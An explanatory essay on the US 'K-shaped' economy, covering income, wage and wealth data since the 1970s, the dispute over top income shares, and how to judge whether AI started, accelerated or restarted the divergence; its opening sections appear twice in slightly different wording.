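# Does AI cause the K-shaped economy, or speed up a divergence that began in the 1970s?

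## The K-shaped economy and what the income data show since the 1970s

In a K-shaped economy, the fortunes of the better-off rise while those of the rest stagnate or fall, so the two lines diverge on a chart like the arms of the letter K. Americans have used the phrase since 2020, first for the recovery from the pandemic and then, more loosely, for any widening gap between rich and poor. The incomes of the best-off Americans have pulled away from those in the middle since the late 1970s, and economists have argued for decades over whether computers, powerful firms, weaker unions or government policy caused this. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so how much of the divergence it could have caused depends first on when the various gaps opened.

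### The term

In 2020 forecasters described possible recoveries from the Covid recession by letter: V for a sharp fall and quick rebound, U for a slower recovery, and L for a prolonged slump. An anonymous Twitter user called Ivan the K asked why nobody was talking about a K, according to Rogelberg, Roytburg and Lichtenberg (2026) in *Economists agree*. Peter Atwater, who teaches economics at William & Mary, popularised the idea. In ABC News' *As COVID-19 financial crisis wages on, some economists warn*, he defined it as a sharp rebound for some people and a continuing decline for others, and this early definition fitted events at the time. Professionals worked from home while share prices rose, and mass layoffs at factories, restaurants and entertainment venues pushed unemployment to nearly 15 per cent, according to Rugaber (2025) in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*.

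In NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?*, Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, stresses that the K originally meant the poor were getting poorer while the rich got richer. Federal relief payments hid the losses among the poor for a while. When the payments ended, the poverty rate rose from 7.8 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, while the richest tenth kept gaining.

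People later began to use "K-shaped" as another word for inequality, which is a weaker claim. Suppose a poor household's income rises from $20,000 to $21,000 while a rich one's rises from $200,000 to $230,000. The gap has widened in dollars and as a ratio, but neither household is worse off, so this is not a K in Strain's strict sense. Most of the American record looks more like this example than like 2020. NPR notes that the wealth gap has mostly grown this way since 1989, with the poor gaining a little and the rich a lot.

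The phrase became less common in 2023 and 2024, when low-paid workers were catching up, and came back in 2025 as hiring slowed. That December, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the pattern "clearly a thing".

### What each measure counts

Much of the quarrel over the K comes from people comparing different quantities, so the definitions matter more than usual here.

Half of all households have more than the median household income and half have less. Economists call the figure "real" when it is adjusted for inflation. The official American figure counts cash income before tax, including wages, investment income and Social Security, but leaves out food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It can rise simply because more members of a household work.

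Percentile ratios measure how widely wages are spread. The 90/10 ratio divides the hourly wage at the 90th percentile, where 90 per cent of workers earn less, by the wage at the 10th percentile, where only 10 per cent earn less. The 90/50 ratio divides the same high wage by the median. Neither ratio captures the incomes of the very rich, so for them economists use the top income share, the part of all income that goes to the highest-earning 1 per cent (or 10, or 0.1).

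The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as pay, as opposed to profit, interest and rent. It differs from pay inequality because it can fall even if all workers are paid equally.

All of these concern income, which is what people receive over a year. Wealth is what they own at a given moment, minus their debts. A rise in share prices makes shareholders wealthier at once, even if no income statistic changes, which is one reason the K shape can appear in one dataset but not in another.

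### The main series

The table shows household income from *Real Median Household Income in the United States* (2026), published by FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, alongside two wage ratios. The ratios are calculated from the percentile wages in the Economic Policy Institute's *High-end wages grew twice as fast as low- and middle-wages since 1979* and the 2025 dollar wages in Gould and Fast's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* (2026). The institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, bases its figures on the government's monthly household survey.

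| | 1979 | 1989 | 2000 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real median household income (2025 dollars) | 61,910 (1984) | 67,880 | 73,560 | 85,320 | 87,460 |
| 90/50 wage ratio | 1.99 | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 90/10 wage ratio | 3.47 | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.75 | 4.43 |

Real median household income rose from $56,230 in 1967, the first year of official data, to a record $87,460 in 2025, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*. Median income was lower in 2012 than in 1999, and most of the later growth came between 2013 and 2019, when it rose 19 per cent. Some of that rise may reflect changes the Census Bureau made to its methods in 2013 and 2017. From 2019 to 2025, median income rose only 2.5 per cent, according to Rugaber (2026) in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*.

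The 90/10 ratio rose sharply in the 1980s, when real pay at the bottom fell by about a sixth, and has not moved as far or as fast since. In 2025 it was about the same as in 1989. The 90/50 ratio rose slowly for nearly four decades, reached about 2.5 by 2016, and has stayed there. After 2000, wages at the bottom roughly kept pace with the middle, while the gap between the middle and the top widened. The 95th-percentile wage rose from 2.87 times the median in 2000 to 3.47 times in 2019, according to the institute's older table, *Hourly wages of all workers, by wage percentile, selected years, 2000–2019*.

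Household incomes are far more spread out than hourly wages because households differ in how many people work and in what they own. In 2025, the household at the 90th percentile had an income of $261,300 and the one at the 10th had about $20,010. The ratio between them was just over 13, compared with 12.7 in 2024 and a record 13.5 in 2021.

Wealth is even more unequally distributed than income. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine the national balance sheet with a survey of household finances, begin only in the third quarter of 1989, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. Voronoi, a publisher of charts, uses these accounts to report that the richest 1 per cent held 22.8 per cent of household wealth in 1989 and 30.8 per cent in 2024, while the bottom half's share fell from 3.5 to 2.8 per cent. The gap levelled off for several years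 in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and then three strong years on the stock market widened it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts the top 1 per cent's share at 32.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

### How much has the top 1 per cent gained?

Household surveys capture very high pay poorly, so researchers use administrative records to study the top 1 per cent. Using Social Security records, the Economic Policy Institute found that the average wage of the top 1 per cent rose 182 per cent in real terms from 1979 to 2023, compared with 44 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. An earlier analysis by the institute, republished by Portside, found that the top 1 per cent's share of all wages rose from 7.3 per cent in 1979 to 13.8 per cent in 2000 and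 then changed little, reaching 14.1 per cent in 2007 and returning to 13.8 per cent in 2020.

But the very rich live largely on business profits, dividends and interest, and two teams of economists disagree sharply about how much their share of income has grown. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the Paris School of Economics and Berkeley, find a large rise. Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation find little once taxes and transfers (benefits such as Social Security and food aid) are counted. The Tax Policy Center's primer on the dispute, *Measuring Income Inequality*, reports that the top 1 per cent's share after taxes and transfers rose from 9 per cent in 1960 to 15 per cent in 2019 on the Piketty team's estimates, and from 8 to 9 per cent on Auten and Splinter's. For the period since 1979, CEPR, another left-leaning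 think tank, quotes a rise from 13 to 19 per cent on the Piketty team's figures and a rise of about one percentage point on Auten and Splinter's. The 13 per cent is a commentator's round number, so I don't rely on it, but the other figures are enough to show the size of the disagreement.

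## The K-shaped economy and what the income data show since the 1970s

In a K-shaped economy, the fortunes of the better-off rise while those of everyone else stagnate or fall, like the diverging arms of the letter K. Americans have used the phrase since 2020, first for the recovery from the pandemic and then, more loosely, for any widening gap between rich and poor. But the incomes of the best-off Americans have been pulling away from those in the middle since the late 1970s, and economists have argued for decades over whether computers, powerful firms, weaker unions or government policy caused this. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so how much of the divergence can be attributed to it depends first on when the various gaps opened.

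### The term

In 2020 forecasters were sorting possible recoveries from the Covid recession by letter: V for a sharp fall and a quick rebound, U for a slower one, and L for a slump that drags on. An anonymous Twitter user called Ivan the K asked why nobody was talking about a K (Rogelberg, Roytburg and Lichtenberg 2026, *Economists agree*). Peter Atwater, who teaches economics at William & Mary in Virginia, took up the idea and spread it. His early definition was a sharp rebound for some people and a continuing decline for others (ABC News, *As COVID-19 financial crisis wages on, some economists warn*). This fitted 2020, when professionals worked from home and share prices rose, while mass layoffs at factories, restaurants and entertainment venues pushed unemployment to nearly 15 per cent (Rugaber 2025, *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*).

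In NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?*, Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, stresses that the K was originally a strong claim, that the poor were getting poorer while the rich got richer. Federal relief payments hid the damage to the poor for a while. When they ended, the poverty rate rose from 7.8 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, while the richest tenth kept gaining.

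Then people began to use "K-shaped" to mean inequality, which is a weaker claim. Suppose a poor household's income goes from $20,000 to $21,000 while a rich one's goes from $200,000 to $230,000. The gap has widened in dollars and as a ratio, but neither household is worse off, so there is no K in Strain's strict sense. Much of the American record looks more like this example than like 2020. NPR notes that since 1989 the wealth gap has mostly grown while poor people were also gaining.

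People used the phrase less in 2023 and 2024, when low-paid workers were catching up, but it came back in 2025 as hiring slowed. In December 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the pattern "clearly a thing".

### What each measure counts

Much of the quarrel over the K comes from people comparing different quantities, so the definitions matter more than usual here.

Half of all households have more than the median household income and half have less. Economists call the figure "real" when it is adjusted for inflation. The official American figure counts cash income before tax, including wages, investment income and Social Security, but leaves out food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Median household income can rise simply because more members of a household work.

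Percentile ratios describe the spread around the middle. The 90/10 wage ratio divides the hourly wage at the 90th percentile, where 90 per cent of workers earn less, by the wage at the 10th percentile, where only 10 per cent earn less. The 90/50 ratio divides the 90th-percentile wage by the median. Neither ratio captures incomes at the very top, so for those economists use the top income share, which is the share of all income that goes to the highest-earning 1 per cent (or 10 or 0.1 per cent).

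Another measure is the labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay rather than to profit, interest and rent. It can fall even if all workers are paid equally.

All of these concern income, which people receive over a year. Wealth is what people own at a given moment, minus their debts. A rise in share prices makes shareholders wealthier at once, even if no income statistic changes. This is one reason a K-shaped divergence can appear in one dataset but not in another.

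### The main series

The table shows median household income alongside two wage ratios. The income data come from *Real Median Household Income in the United States* (2026) on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The ratios are calculated from the percentile wages in the Economic Policy Institute's *High-end wages grew twice as fast as low- and middle-wages since 1979* and the 2025 dollar wages in Gould and Fast's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* (2026). The institute is a left-leaning think tank in Washington that uses data from the government's monthly household survey.

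| | 1979 | 1989 | 2000 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real median household income (2025 dollars) | 61,910 (1984) | 67,880 | 73,560 | 85,320 | 87,460 |
| 90/50 wage ratio | 1.99 | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 90/10 wage ratio | 3.47 | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.75 | 4.43 |

Real median household income rose from $56,230 in 1967, the first year of official data, to a record $87,460 in 2025, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*. Median income was lower in 2012 than in 1999, and most of the later growth came between 2013 and 2019, when it rose 19 per cent. Some of that increase may reflect changes the Census Bureau made to its methods in 2013 and 2017. From 2019 to 2025, median income rose only 2.5 per cent, according to Rugaber (2026) in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*.

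The 90/10 wage ratio rose most sharply in the 1980s, when real pay at the bottom fell by about a sixth, and in 2025 it was about the same as in 1989. The 90/50 ratio rose slowly for nearly four decades and then levelled off at around 2.5, which it had reached by 2016. After 2000, wages at the bottom roughly kept pace with the middle, while wages near the top grew faster. The wage at the 95th percentile rose from 2.87 times the median in 2000 to 3.47 times in 2019, according to an older Economic Policy Institute table, *Hourly wages of all workers, by wage percentile, selected years, 2000–2019*.

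Household incomes are far more spread out than hourly wages because households differ in how many people work and in what they own. In 2025, the household at the 90th percentile had an income of $261,300, just over 13 times the income of about $20,010 at the 10th percentile. The ratio was 12.7 in 2024 and a record 13.5 in 2021.

Wealth is more unequal than income. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the accounts combine the national balance sheet with a survey of household finances, and that they begin only in the third quarter of 1989. Voronoi, a publisher of charts, reports from Fed data that the richest 1 per cent held 22.8 per cent of household wealth in 1989 and 30.8 per cent in 2024, while the bottom half's share fell from 3.5 to 2.8 per cent. The gap levelled off for several years in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and then three strong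 years on the stock market widened it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 the top 1 per cent held 32.5 per cent, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

### How much has the top 1 per cent gained?

Household surveys capture very high pay poorly, so researchers use administrative records for the top 1 per cent. According to the Economic Policy Institute, Social Security records show that the average wage of the top 1 per cent rose 182 per cent in real terms from 1979 to 2023, compared with 44 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. An earlier analysis by the institute, republished by Portside, puts the top 1 per cent's share of all wages at 7.3 per cent in 1979, 13.8 per cent in 2000, 14.1 per cent in 2007 and 13.8 per cent in 2020. On wages alone, nearly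 all of the increase in their share came by 2000.

But the very rich also live on business profits, dividends and interest, and two teams of economists disagree sharply about how much the top income share has risen once these are counted. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the Paris School of Economics and Berkeley, find a large rise. Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation find little rise after taxes and transfers (benefits such as Social Security and food aid). The Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality*, a primer on the dispute, reports that the top 1 per cent's share after taxes and transfers rose from 9 per cent in 1960 to 15 per cent in 2019 on the Piketty team's estimates, and from 8 to 9 per cent on Auten and Splinter's. For the period since 1979, CEPR, another left-leaning think tank, quotes a rise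 from 13 to 19 per cent in the Piketty team's series and of about one percentage point in Auten and Splinter's. The 13 per cent is a commentator's round number and is best treated as approximate.

Both teams start from the same tax returns and try to account for all of national income, which is everything the country's residents earn in a year. They use different methods to get from the tax returns to that total.

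Tax returns alone give the highest estimates of top income shares. *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter, 2019) puts the top 1 per cent's share for 2014 at 21.5 per cent using the method of Piketty and Saez (2003), 16.7 per cent using the Congressional Budget Office's method, and 13.1 per cent using its own. Some of the difference comes from changes in marriage and tax law. When fewer people marry, the number of separate returns grows, so the top 1 per cent of returns includes more rich couples. After Congress cut the top personal tax rate in 1986, many business owners began to report on their personal returns profits that had previously stayed inside corporations. This change in reporting raised measured top incomes without making anyone richer.

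The remaining income appears on no tax return, so researchers have to assume who received it, and that assumption can greatly change their estimate of the top 1 per cent's share. In a hypothetical economy with a total income of 100, tax returns show 60, and the top 1 per cent report 12 of that 60, or a fifth. If the missing 40 is distributed in the same way as reported income, the top 1 per cent receive another 8, and their share of total income is 20 per cent. If they receive only a twentieth of the missing 40, which is 2, their share is 14 per cent, even though the tax returns are the same.

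People hide some of the missing income from the tax authorities. Piketty and colleagues assign this hidden income in proportion to what people report, as Brookings explains, while Auten and Splinter assign it using tax audits. Splinter calls this the most consequential difference between the two series and argues, in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), that his and Auten's figures agree with special audit studies. Daniel Reck and John Iselin of the University of Maryland object that the random audits do not cover pass-through income, which is the profits of partnerships and similar firms that owners declare on their own returns. According to Reck's summary, reprinted by the economics blog himaginary (2024), that income grew sharply in the top 1 per cent after 1986. If the audits miss the kind of income in which the rich have gained most, they cannot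 show that hidden income has shifted towards the poor.

Another part is income that the law leaves untaxed. Depreciation, the allowance for wear on buildings and machines, matters most here. Suppose a partnership that owns apartment blocks takes in 100 after running costs, its buildings lose 10 in true value, and tax law lets the partners deduct 70. They report 30, the national accounts record 90, and the difference of 60 belongs to the partners. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, say that Auten and Splinter assigned this income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich. In a thread that himaginary (2024) translated, Zucman put the sum at about $400 billion for 2019 and complained that they had assigned it to Uber drivers and small farmers.

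Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) also make an arithmetic argument in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*. Nobody disputes that the income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. If the top share of total income stayed flat, the income missing from tax returns must have become much more equal. In the invented economy, let the top's part of the reported 60 rise from 6 to 12. Its share of the total can stay at 14 per cent only if its part of the missing 40 falls from 8 to 2. Piketty, Saez and Zucman find such a large fall implausible. The shift of 1986 makes it somewhat more plausible, because it did move rich people's profits onto the tax returns counted here. The main question is whether it moved enough of them.

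Auten and Splinter replied in December 2023 that they had already dealt with depreciation and that other reasonable assumptions change their top income shares little. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes the reply. The specific charge about partnerships came seven months after their reply.

The last step is to account for taxes and transfers, which removes most of the remaining upward trend in Auten and Splinter's series, as Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* points out. This step also requires a judgement about how to allocate government spending that has no individual recipient, such as spending on schools or defence. Dividing it equally per person produces a lower top share than dividing it in proportion to income.

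Brookings observes that many of the Piketty team's choices raise measured inequality and almost all of Auten and Splinter's lower it, which is a reason to distrust both estimates. The partnership criticism looks hard to answer, since it concerns who owns a known kind of business, and correcting for it would raise both the level and the growth of Auten and Splinter's top share. It does not affect their point about taxes and transfers. Auten and Splinter (2024) themselves say in *Income Inequality in the United States* that top shares before tax have increased, though less than others claim. So even on their figures, a theory of how technology affected market incomes has a rise to explain, though a smaller one. The dispute does not affect the 90/50 and 90/10 ratios, which are calculated from wages and require no assumptions about partnerships.

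### Productivity and typical pay

A related dispute is about whether pay has kept up with productivity, or output per hour of work. Productivity rose 80.9 per cent from 1979 to 2024, while hourly compensation, adjusted for inflation, rose 29.4 per cent, according to Inequality.org's *Income Inequality*. Gould and Fast calculate that the median wage would have been $36.69 an hour in 2025, instead of $25.67, if it had kept up with productivity.

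The size of the gap depends on what one compares, and an identity shows how:

productivity ÷ typical real pay = (1 ÷ labour share) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices) × (average pay ÷ typical pay)

Typical pay can lag behind productivity for three reasons. Profits can take a larger share of total income, which lowers the labour share. The prices of what workers buy can rise faster than the prices of what they make, in which case the gap partly reflects differences between price indexes, and employers need not have gained from it. The best-paid workers can also pull average pay further above the median. Leaving out health insurance and pensions widens the measured gap further whenever these benefits grow faster than wages.

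Critics of the well-known chart of productivity and typical pay usually switch to average pay, include benefits and use the same price index for both lines. These changes close much of the gap, but partly by leaving out inequality among workers, which many readers of the chart care about. That inequality appears to matter a good deal. In the Economic Policy Institute's own figures, average annual wages rose 65.2 per cent between 1979 and 2023, while those of the bottom nine-tenths rose 44 per cent. (Annual wages also rise when people work more hours, so the comparison with hourly productivity is rough.) AFT's *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis* blames executives, well-paid professionals and shareholders together, which combines two different changes. Gains for executives and professionals raise average pay relative to typical pay, while gains for shareholders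 lower the labour share, which fell in the years before 2019.

### When each gap widened, paused or narrowed

The wage figures below are real hourly wages from the Economic Policy Institute series except where another source appears.

- 1979 to 1988: the gap opens at both ends. Pay at the 10th percentile falls 16 per cent, the median gains 1 per cent and the 90th percentile gains 9 per cent.
- 1988 to 1995: a near standstill. The 90/10 ratio stays at about 4.5 and the 90/50 ratio edges up.
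- 1995 to 2000: unemployment is low and pay rises everywhere, by 10 per cent at the bottom and 9 per cent at the 90th percentile. The 90/10 ratio narrows slightly.
- 2000 to 2013: the top leaves the middle behind. The 90th percentile gains 14 per cent and the median 4 per cent. Yet the pay gap between more and less educated workers, which had grown markedly until 2000, has stopped growing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2018* (2019).
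- 2013 to 2019: unemployment falls again and the bottom gains fastest. This period and 1995 to 2000 together supplied 90 per cent of all the wage growth that the bottom nine-tenths had in forty years, as Common Dreams (2021) reports from the institute's work.
- 2019 to 2024: low wages rise 15 per cent, twice as fast as high ones, and the 90/10 ratio drops to 4.4. The 90/50 ratio does not narrow. The top tenth's share of all income still reaches its highest level since 2000, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*.
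- 2025: the catching-up stops. Pay at the 10th percentile falls 0.3 per cent while the median rises 0.8 per cent. Real income grows 1.5 per cent for the poorest fifth of households and 2.1 per cent overall, in figures that Equitable Growth (2026) took from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Generative AI is unlikely to have caused the long divergence, because both wage ratios had finished rising before it became a mass product. Of these series, only wealth has clearly widened since 2022. The reversal at the bottom in 2025 covers a single year, in which the job market was weakening.

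### Is it a C now?

On 4 August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, "I can say here definitively, the K-shaped economy is over." He preferred to call it C-shaped, with the lower arm curling back up. *Bessent said the K-shaped economy 'is over.' Here's what financial experts say* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) traces the letter C to Christopher Nassetta, the head of Hilton, who used it in April to describe a recovery in demand for cheaper hotel rooms. Bessent applied it to wages rather than spending, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics data in which the lowest-paid quarter of workers had gained 5.5 per cent in a year, about three times as much as the top quarter.

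By contrast, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's June figures showed hourly wages growing 3.6 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 3.9 per cent for the highest-paid quarter, and wages for the lowest-paid had not grown faster than those for the highest-paid at any point in 2026 (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent just declared the K-shaped economy is over*).

Both sets of numbers can be right. The Atlanta Fed follows the same people from one year to the next and averages the results over twelve months, so its June figure still reflects much of 2025, when wage growth for low-paid workers was weak. The bureau's weekly earnings cover whoever has a job at the time. They respond faster, but they also rise if low-paid people stop working or work longer hours, even if no one's hourly rate changes. With inflation at 3.4 per cent, Bessent's figures imply a real gain of about 2 per cent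 at the bottom and a real loss at the top, while the Atlanta Fed's imply that hardly anyone gained much.

Strain agrees with Bessent about wages. He told NPR that pay is converging between workers with a high-school diploma and those with a college degree, and he sees the whole episode as a return to normal after the economy ran hot in the stimulus years. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist now at New Century Advisors, thinks the choice of letter distracts from the size of the gap, which barely changes from one business cycle to the next. She also doubts that anyone can settle the question: "Frankly we don't have very good data to answer this question."

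Mark Gertler of New York University described the economy to Ramirez Uribe as a "tilted K", in which wages grow modestly for everyone and a booming stock market lifts the upper arm. This description fits more of the figures than any other. In the second quarter of 2026, the last before Bessent spoke, the top 1 per cent's share of wealth rose from 31.7 to 32.5 per cent.

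## What it means to say that AI causes, accelerates or restarts the divergence

Gertler's "tilted K" describes the American economy in 2026. To estimate how much of the tilt comes from AI, one has to compare that economy with the one the United States would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. Economists call this unobserved economy the counterfactual. Much of the public disagreement about AI and the K-shaped economy is about the counterfactual, though people rarely say so.

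### Four claims

Take any measure of the gap, such as the 90/50 wage ratio or the top 1 per cent's share of wealth, and write:

observed gap = baseline + AI's contribution

The baseline is what the gap would have been without AI. AI's contribution is the observed gap minus the baseline, and it is negative if AI narrowed the gap. Statistical agencies measure only the observed gap, so anyone who estimates AI's contribution has to assume a baseline, whether or not they state it.

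Four different claims follow from how the two terms move.

- AI started the divergence. Without AI the gap would never have opened, so the baseline is flat from the late 1970s and AI supplies the whole rise.
- AI accelerates the divergence. The baseline rises anyway and AI adds to the slope.
- AI restarts or sustains the divergence. The baseline is flat or falling, and the gap keeps widening only because of AI. "Restarts" fits if the gap had stopped growing before AI arrived, and "sustains" if it was still growing but would otherwise have stopped.
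- AI narrows the gap. AI's contribution is negative. The observed gap can still widen if the baseline rises by more than AI takes off.

To say that AI accelerates the divergence is also to make a causal claim. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause as something without which a case of disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later. By that definition, if AI makes the gap reach a given size five years earlier, it is one of the causes of the gap being that size now.

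### One path, four baselines

Suppose a wage ratio was 2.00 in 1980 and 2.50 in 2022, and reaches 2.60 in 2030. People who accept these invented numbers can still disagree about what the ratio would have been in 2030 without AI.

| Ratio in 2030 without AI | Change in baseline from 2022 | AI's contribution | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 | +0.06 | +0.04 | AI accelerates the divergence |
| 2.50 | 0 | +0.10 | AI restarts or sustains it |
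| 2.45 | −0.05 | +0.15 | AI restarts or sustains it, and adds more than the whole rise |
| 2.65 | +0.15 | −0.05 | AI narrows the gap |

With the 2.56 baseline, the ratio would have grown by 0.0075 a year and reached 2.60 in about 2035, so AI brought that gap forward by five years. AI did not start the divergence under any of the baselines, because 0.50 of the 0.60 total rise had happened by 2022.

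AI can also have an effect while the ratio stays flat. If the ratio stayed at 2.50 but would have fallen to 2.40 without AI, then AI has added 0.10. The actual 90/50 ratio has been level since 2016, so this could apply to it.

"Without AI" also needs to be defined. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that the number of deaths prevented by eliminating obesity would depend on whether people lost weight through diet and exercise or through liposuction. Similarly, the effect of AI depends largely on what companies would otherwise have done with the money they are spending on data centres. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that this spending is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing, which employs far more people for the same capital. In his version of an economy without AI, demand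 for workers is therefore higher. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. Krugman assumes that the money would have gone into other projects, while the manager assumes that much of it would not have been spent.

### The timing argument

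The argument that AI did not start the divergence has three premises:

1. The gap opened around 1980.
2. AI came into wide use only after 2022.
3. A cause cannot come after its effect.

If all three are true, AI did not open the gap.

It is well established that wages began to diverge in the 1970s, but other gaps opened later. According to a research review by Grossman and Oberfield (2022), *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, the labour share was fairly stable until about 2000, which is still two decades before generative AI. In January 2021, Janet Yellen wrote in her *Day One Message to Staff* as Treasury Secretary that Americans had been living in a K-shaped economy long before Covid.

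The second premise is disputable, because AI is older than chatbots. *Larry Fink's 2026 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors*, from the head of the asset manager BlackRock, notes that data science was changing how investors worked long before generative AI. But even if AI arrived in the early 2010s, it came too late to explain most of the growth in the wage gap, because the 90/50 ratio had made nearly all of its rise by 2013.

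Expectations are consistent with the third premise. When share prices rise today on AI profits that companies may earn in ten years, the cause is what investors believe now. Employers in 1980 were not setting wages based on expectations about today's AI.

So the argument is sound, but it refutes only one of the four claims and has no bearing on what AI has done to the gap since 2022.

### Is AI just the latest stage of computerisation?

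A harder objection is that AI continues a process that began long before 2022. The economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI is in some sense just the latest general-purpose technology, after electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Almost half of American workers used a keyboard at work by 1993, and computerisation hollowed out middle-skill jobs, according to Quartz (2026). If AI and the office computer are part of the same process, it began early enough to have started the divergence.

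Counting all computing as AI changes the question, though, because the comparison is then with an America without computers since the 1970s, rather than one without generative AI since 2022. It also raises AI's share of the divergence without adding to what we know about AI. Levine explains that a factor's share of a disease rises as researchers define the factor more broadly, so long as the people they add are also at higher risk. In an extreme case, one could attribute 100 per cent of breast cancer to being over 15.

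AI could not exist without computers, so computers are among the causes of any effect AI has, but that does not make AI a cause of the effects computers had in 1985.

Related technologies also do not always affect workers in the same way. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* describes research by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, who found that two earlier upheavals, in manufacturing in the early twentieth century and in computing towards its end, had starkly different effects on workers. Jones himself says AI may differ from earlier technologies because automating intelligence could have broader effects.

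If computers did widen the gap, that is some reason to expect AI to widen it further. This supports the claims that AI accelerates or restarts the divergence, but not the claim that AI started it.

### Does AI "merely" accelerate the divergence?

AI accelerates the divergence only if the gap would have kept widening without it. People who accept the timing argument often assume that it would have, but this is far from clear for wages. Both wage ratios had stopped rising before generative AI arrived, and if that would have continued without AI, any widening it caused would be a restart.

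Economists disagree about how the labour share would have moved without AI. Krugman says it was falling rapidly even before the AI boom and will now fall faster. In a review published in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, Grossman and Oberfield describe a sharp fall after 2000 followed by a levelling off. In a shorter article they put the share at about 56 per cent in 2013 and 58 per cent in 2020. Many economists expected automation, market concentration and an ageing population to push it down further, but Grossman and Oberfield thought other forces would steady it. For example, when capital takes an unusually large share of income, firms have a reason to invent ways of using less of it, and when skills pay well, people stay in education longer.

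Roytburg reports that the labour share had fallen to 52.8 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. If Krugman is right about the baseline, AI can at most have accelerated this decline, but if Grossman and Oberfield are right, something restarted it, and AI is one of several possible causes. Their evidence for a recovery is weak because the 2020 figure includes a pandemic spike that they were unsure would last. But the share had levelled off before the spike, which is enough to make it doubtful that AI merely accelerated the decline.

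The word fits wealth better. Fink calculates that a dollar invested in the American stock market in 1989 has grown to more than 15 times the value of a dollar tied to median wages. But the top 1 per cent's share of wealth also stopped rising for several years before AI took off.

An accelerator can account for most of an increase, so "merely" is also misleading if it suggests that AI's contribution must be small. If the baseline in the invented example had risen only from 2.50 to 2.51, AI would still count as an accelerator, but it would have accounted for nine-tenths of the increase.

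### Why the percentages need not add up to 100

Even when researchers agree on a baseline, they cannot always attribute one share of the divergence to computers, another to weaker unions and the rest to AI, because such a division works only if the causes act independently.

Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to show why. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If people in the last group had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent. If they had never drunk, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8, or 67 per cent. The shares add up to 142 per cent because some cases need both causes and are counted in both calculations.

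The same can happen with AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI alone would widen the wealth gap by 2 points and narrow share ownership alone would widen it by 3, but that together they widen it by 10 because the profits from AI go to a few owners. Without AI, the gap would widen by 3 points instead of 10, so AI accounts for 70 per cent of the increase. With broad share ownership, it would widen by 2 points instead of 10, so narrow ownership accounts for 80 per cent. Fink's argument has this structure. He warns that AI could widen wealth inequality if ownership does not broaden, and he wants to spread share ownership rather than limit AI.

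The total can also be less than 100 per cent. If a company replaces its clerks with software but would otherwise have moved their jobs abroad, removing only the software would not save the jobs, and neither would preventing only the move abroad.

The equation at the start of this section still holds, because AI's contribution includes the effects it has in combination with other causes. But calculating the contribution of unions or market power in the same way would count some of those joint effects again.

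Grossman and Oberfield found that the published explanations for the fall in labour's share of income add up to three or four times the actual fall. Cheaper computers can lead firms to automate and help large firms dominate their markets, so a study of automation and a study of concentration may both count the effects of the same change. Publication bias may add to the total, since economists trying to explain a fall have less reason to study forces that raised the share.

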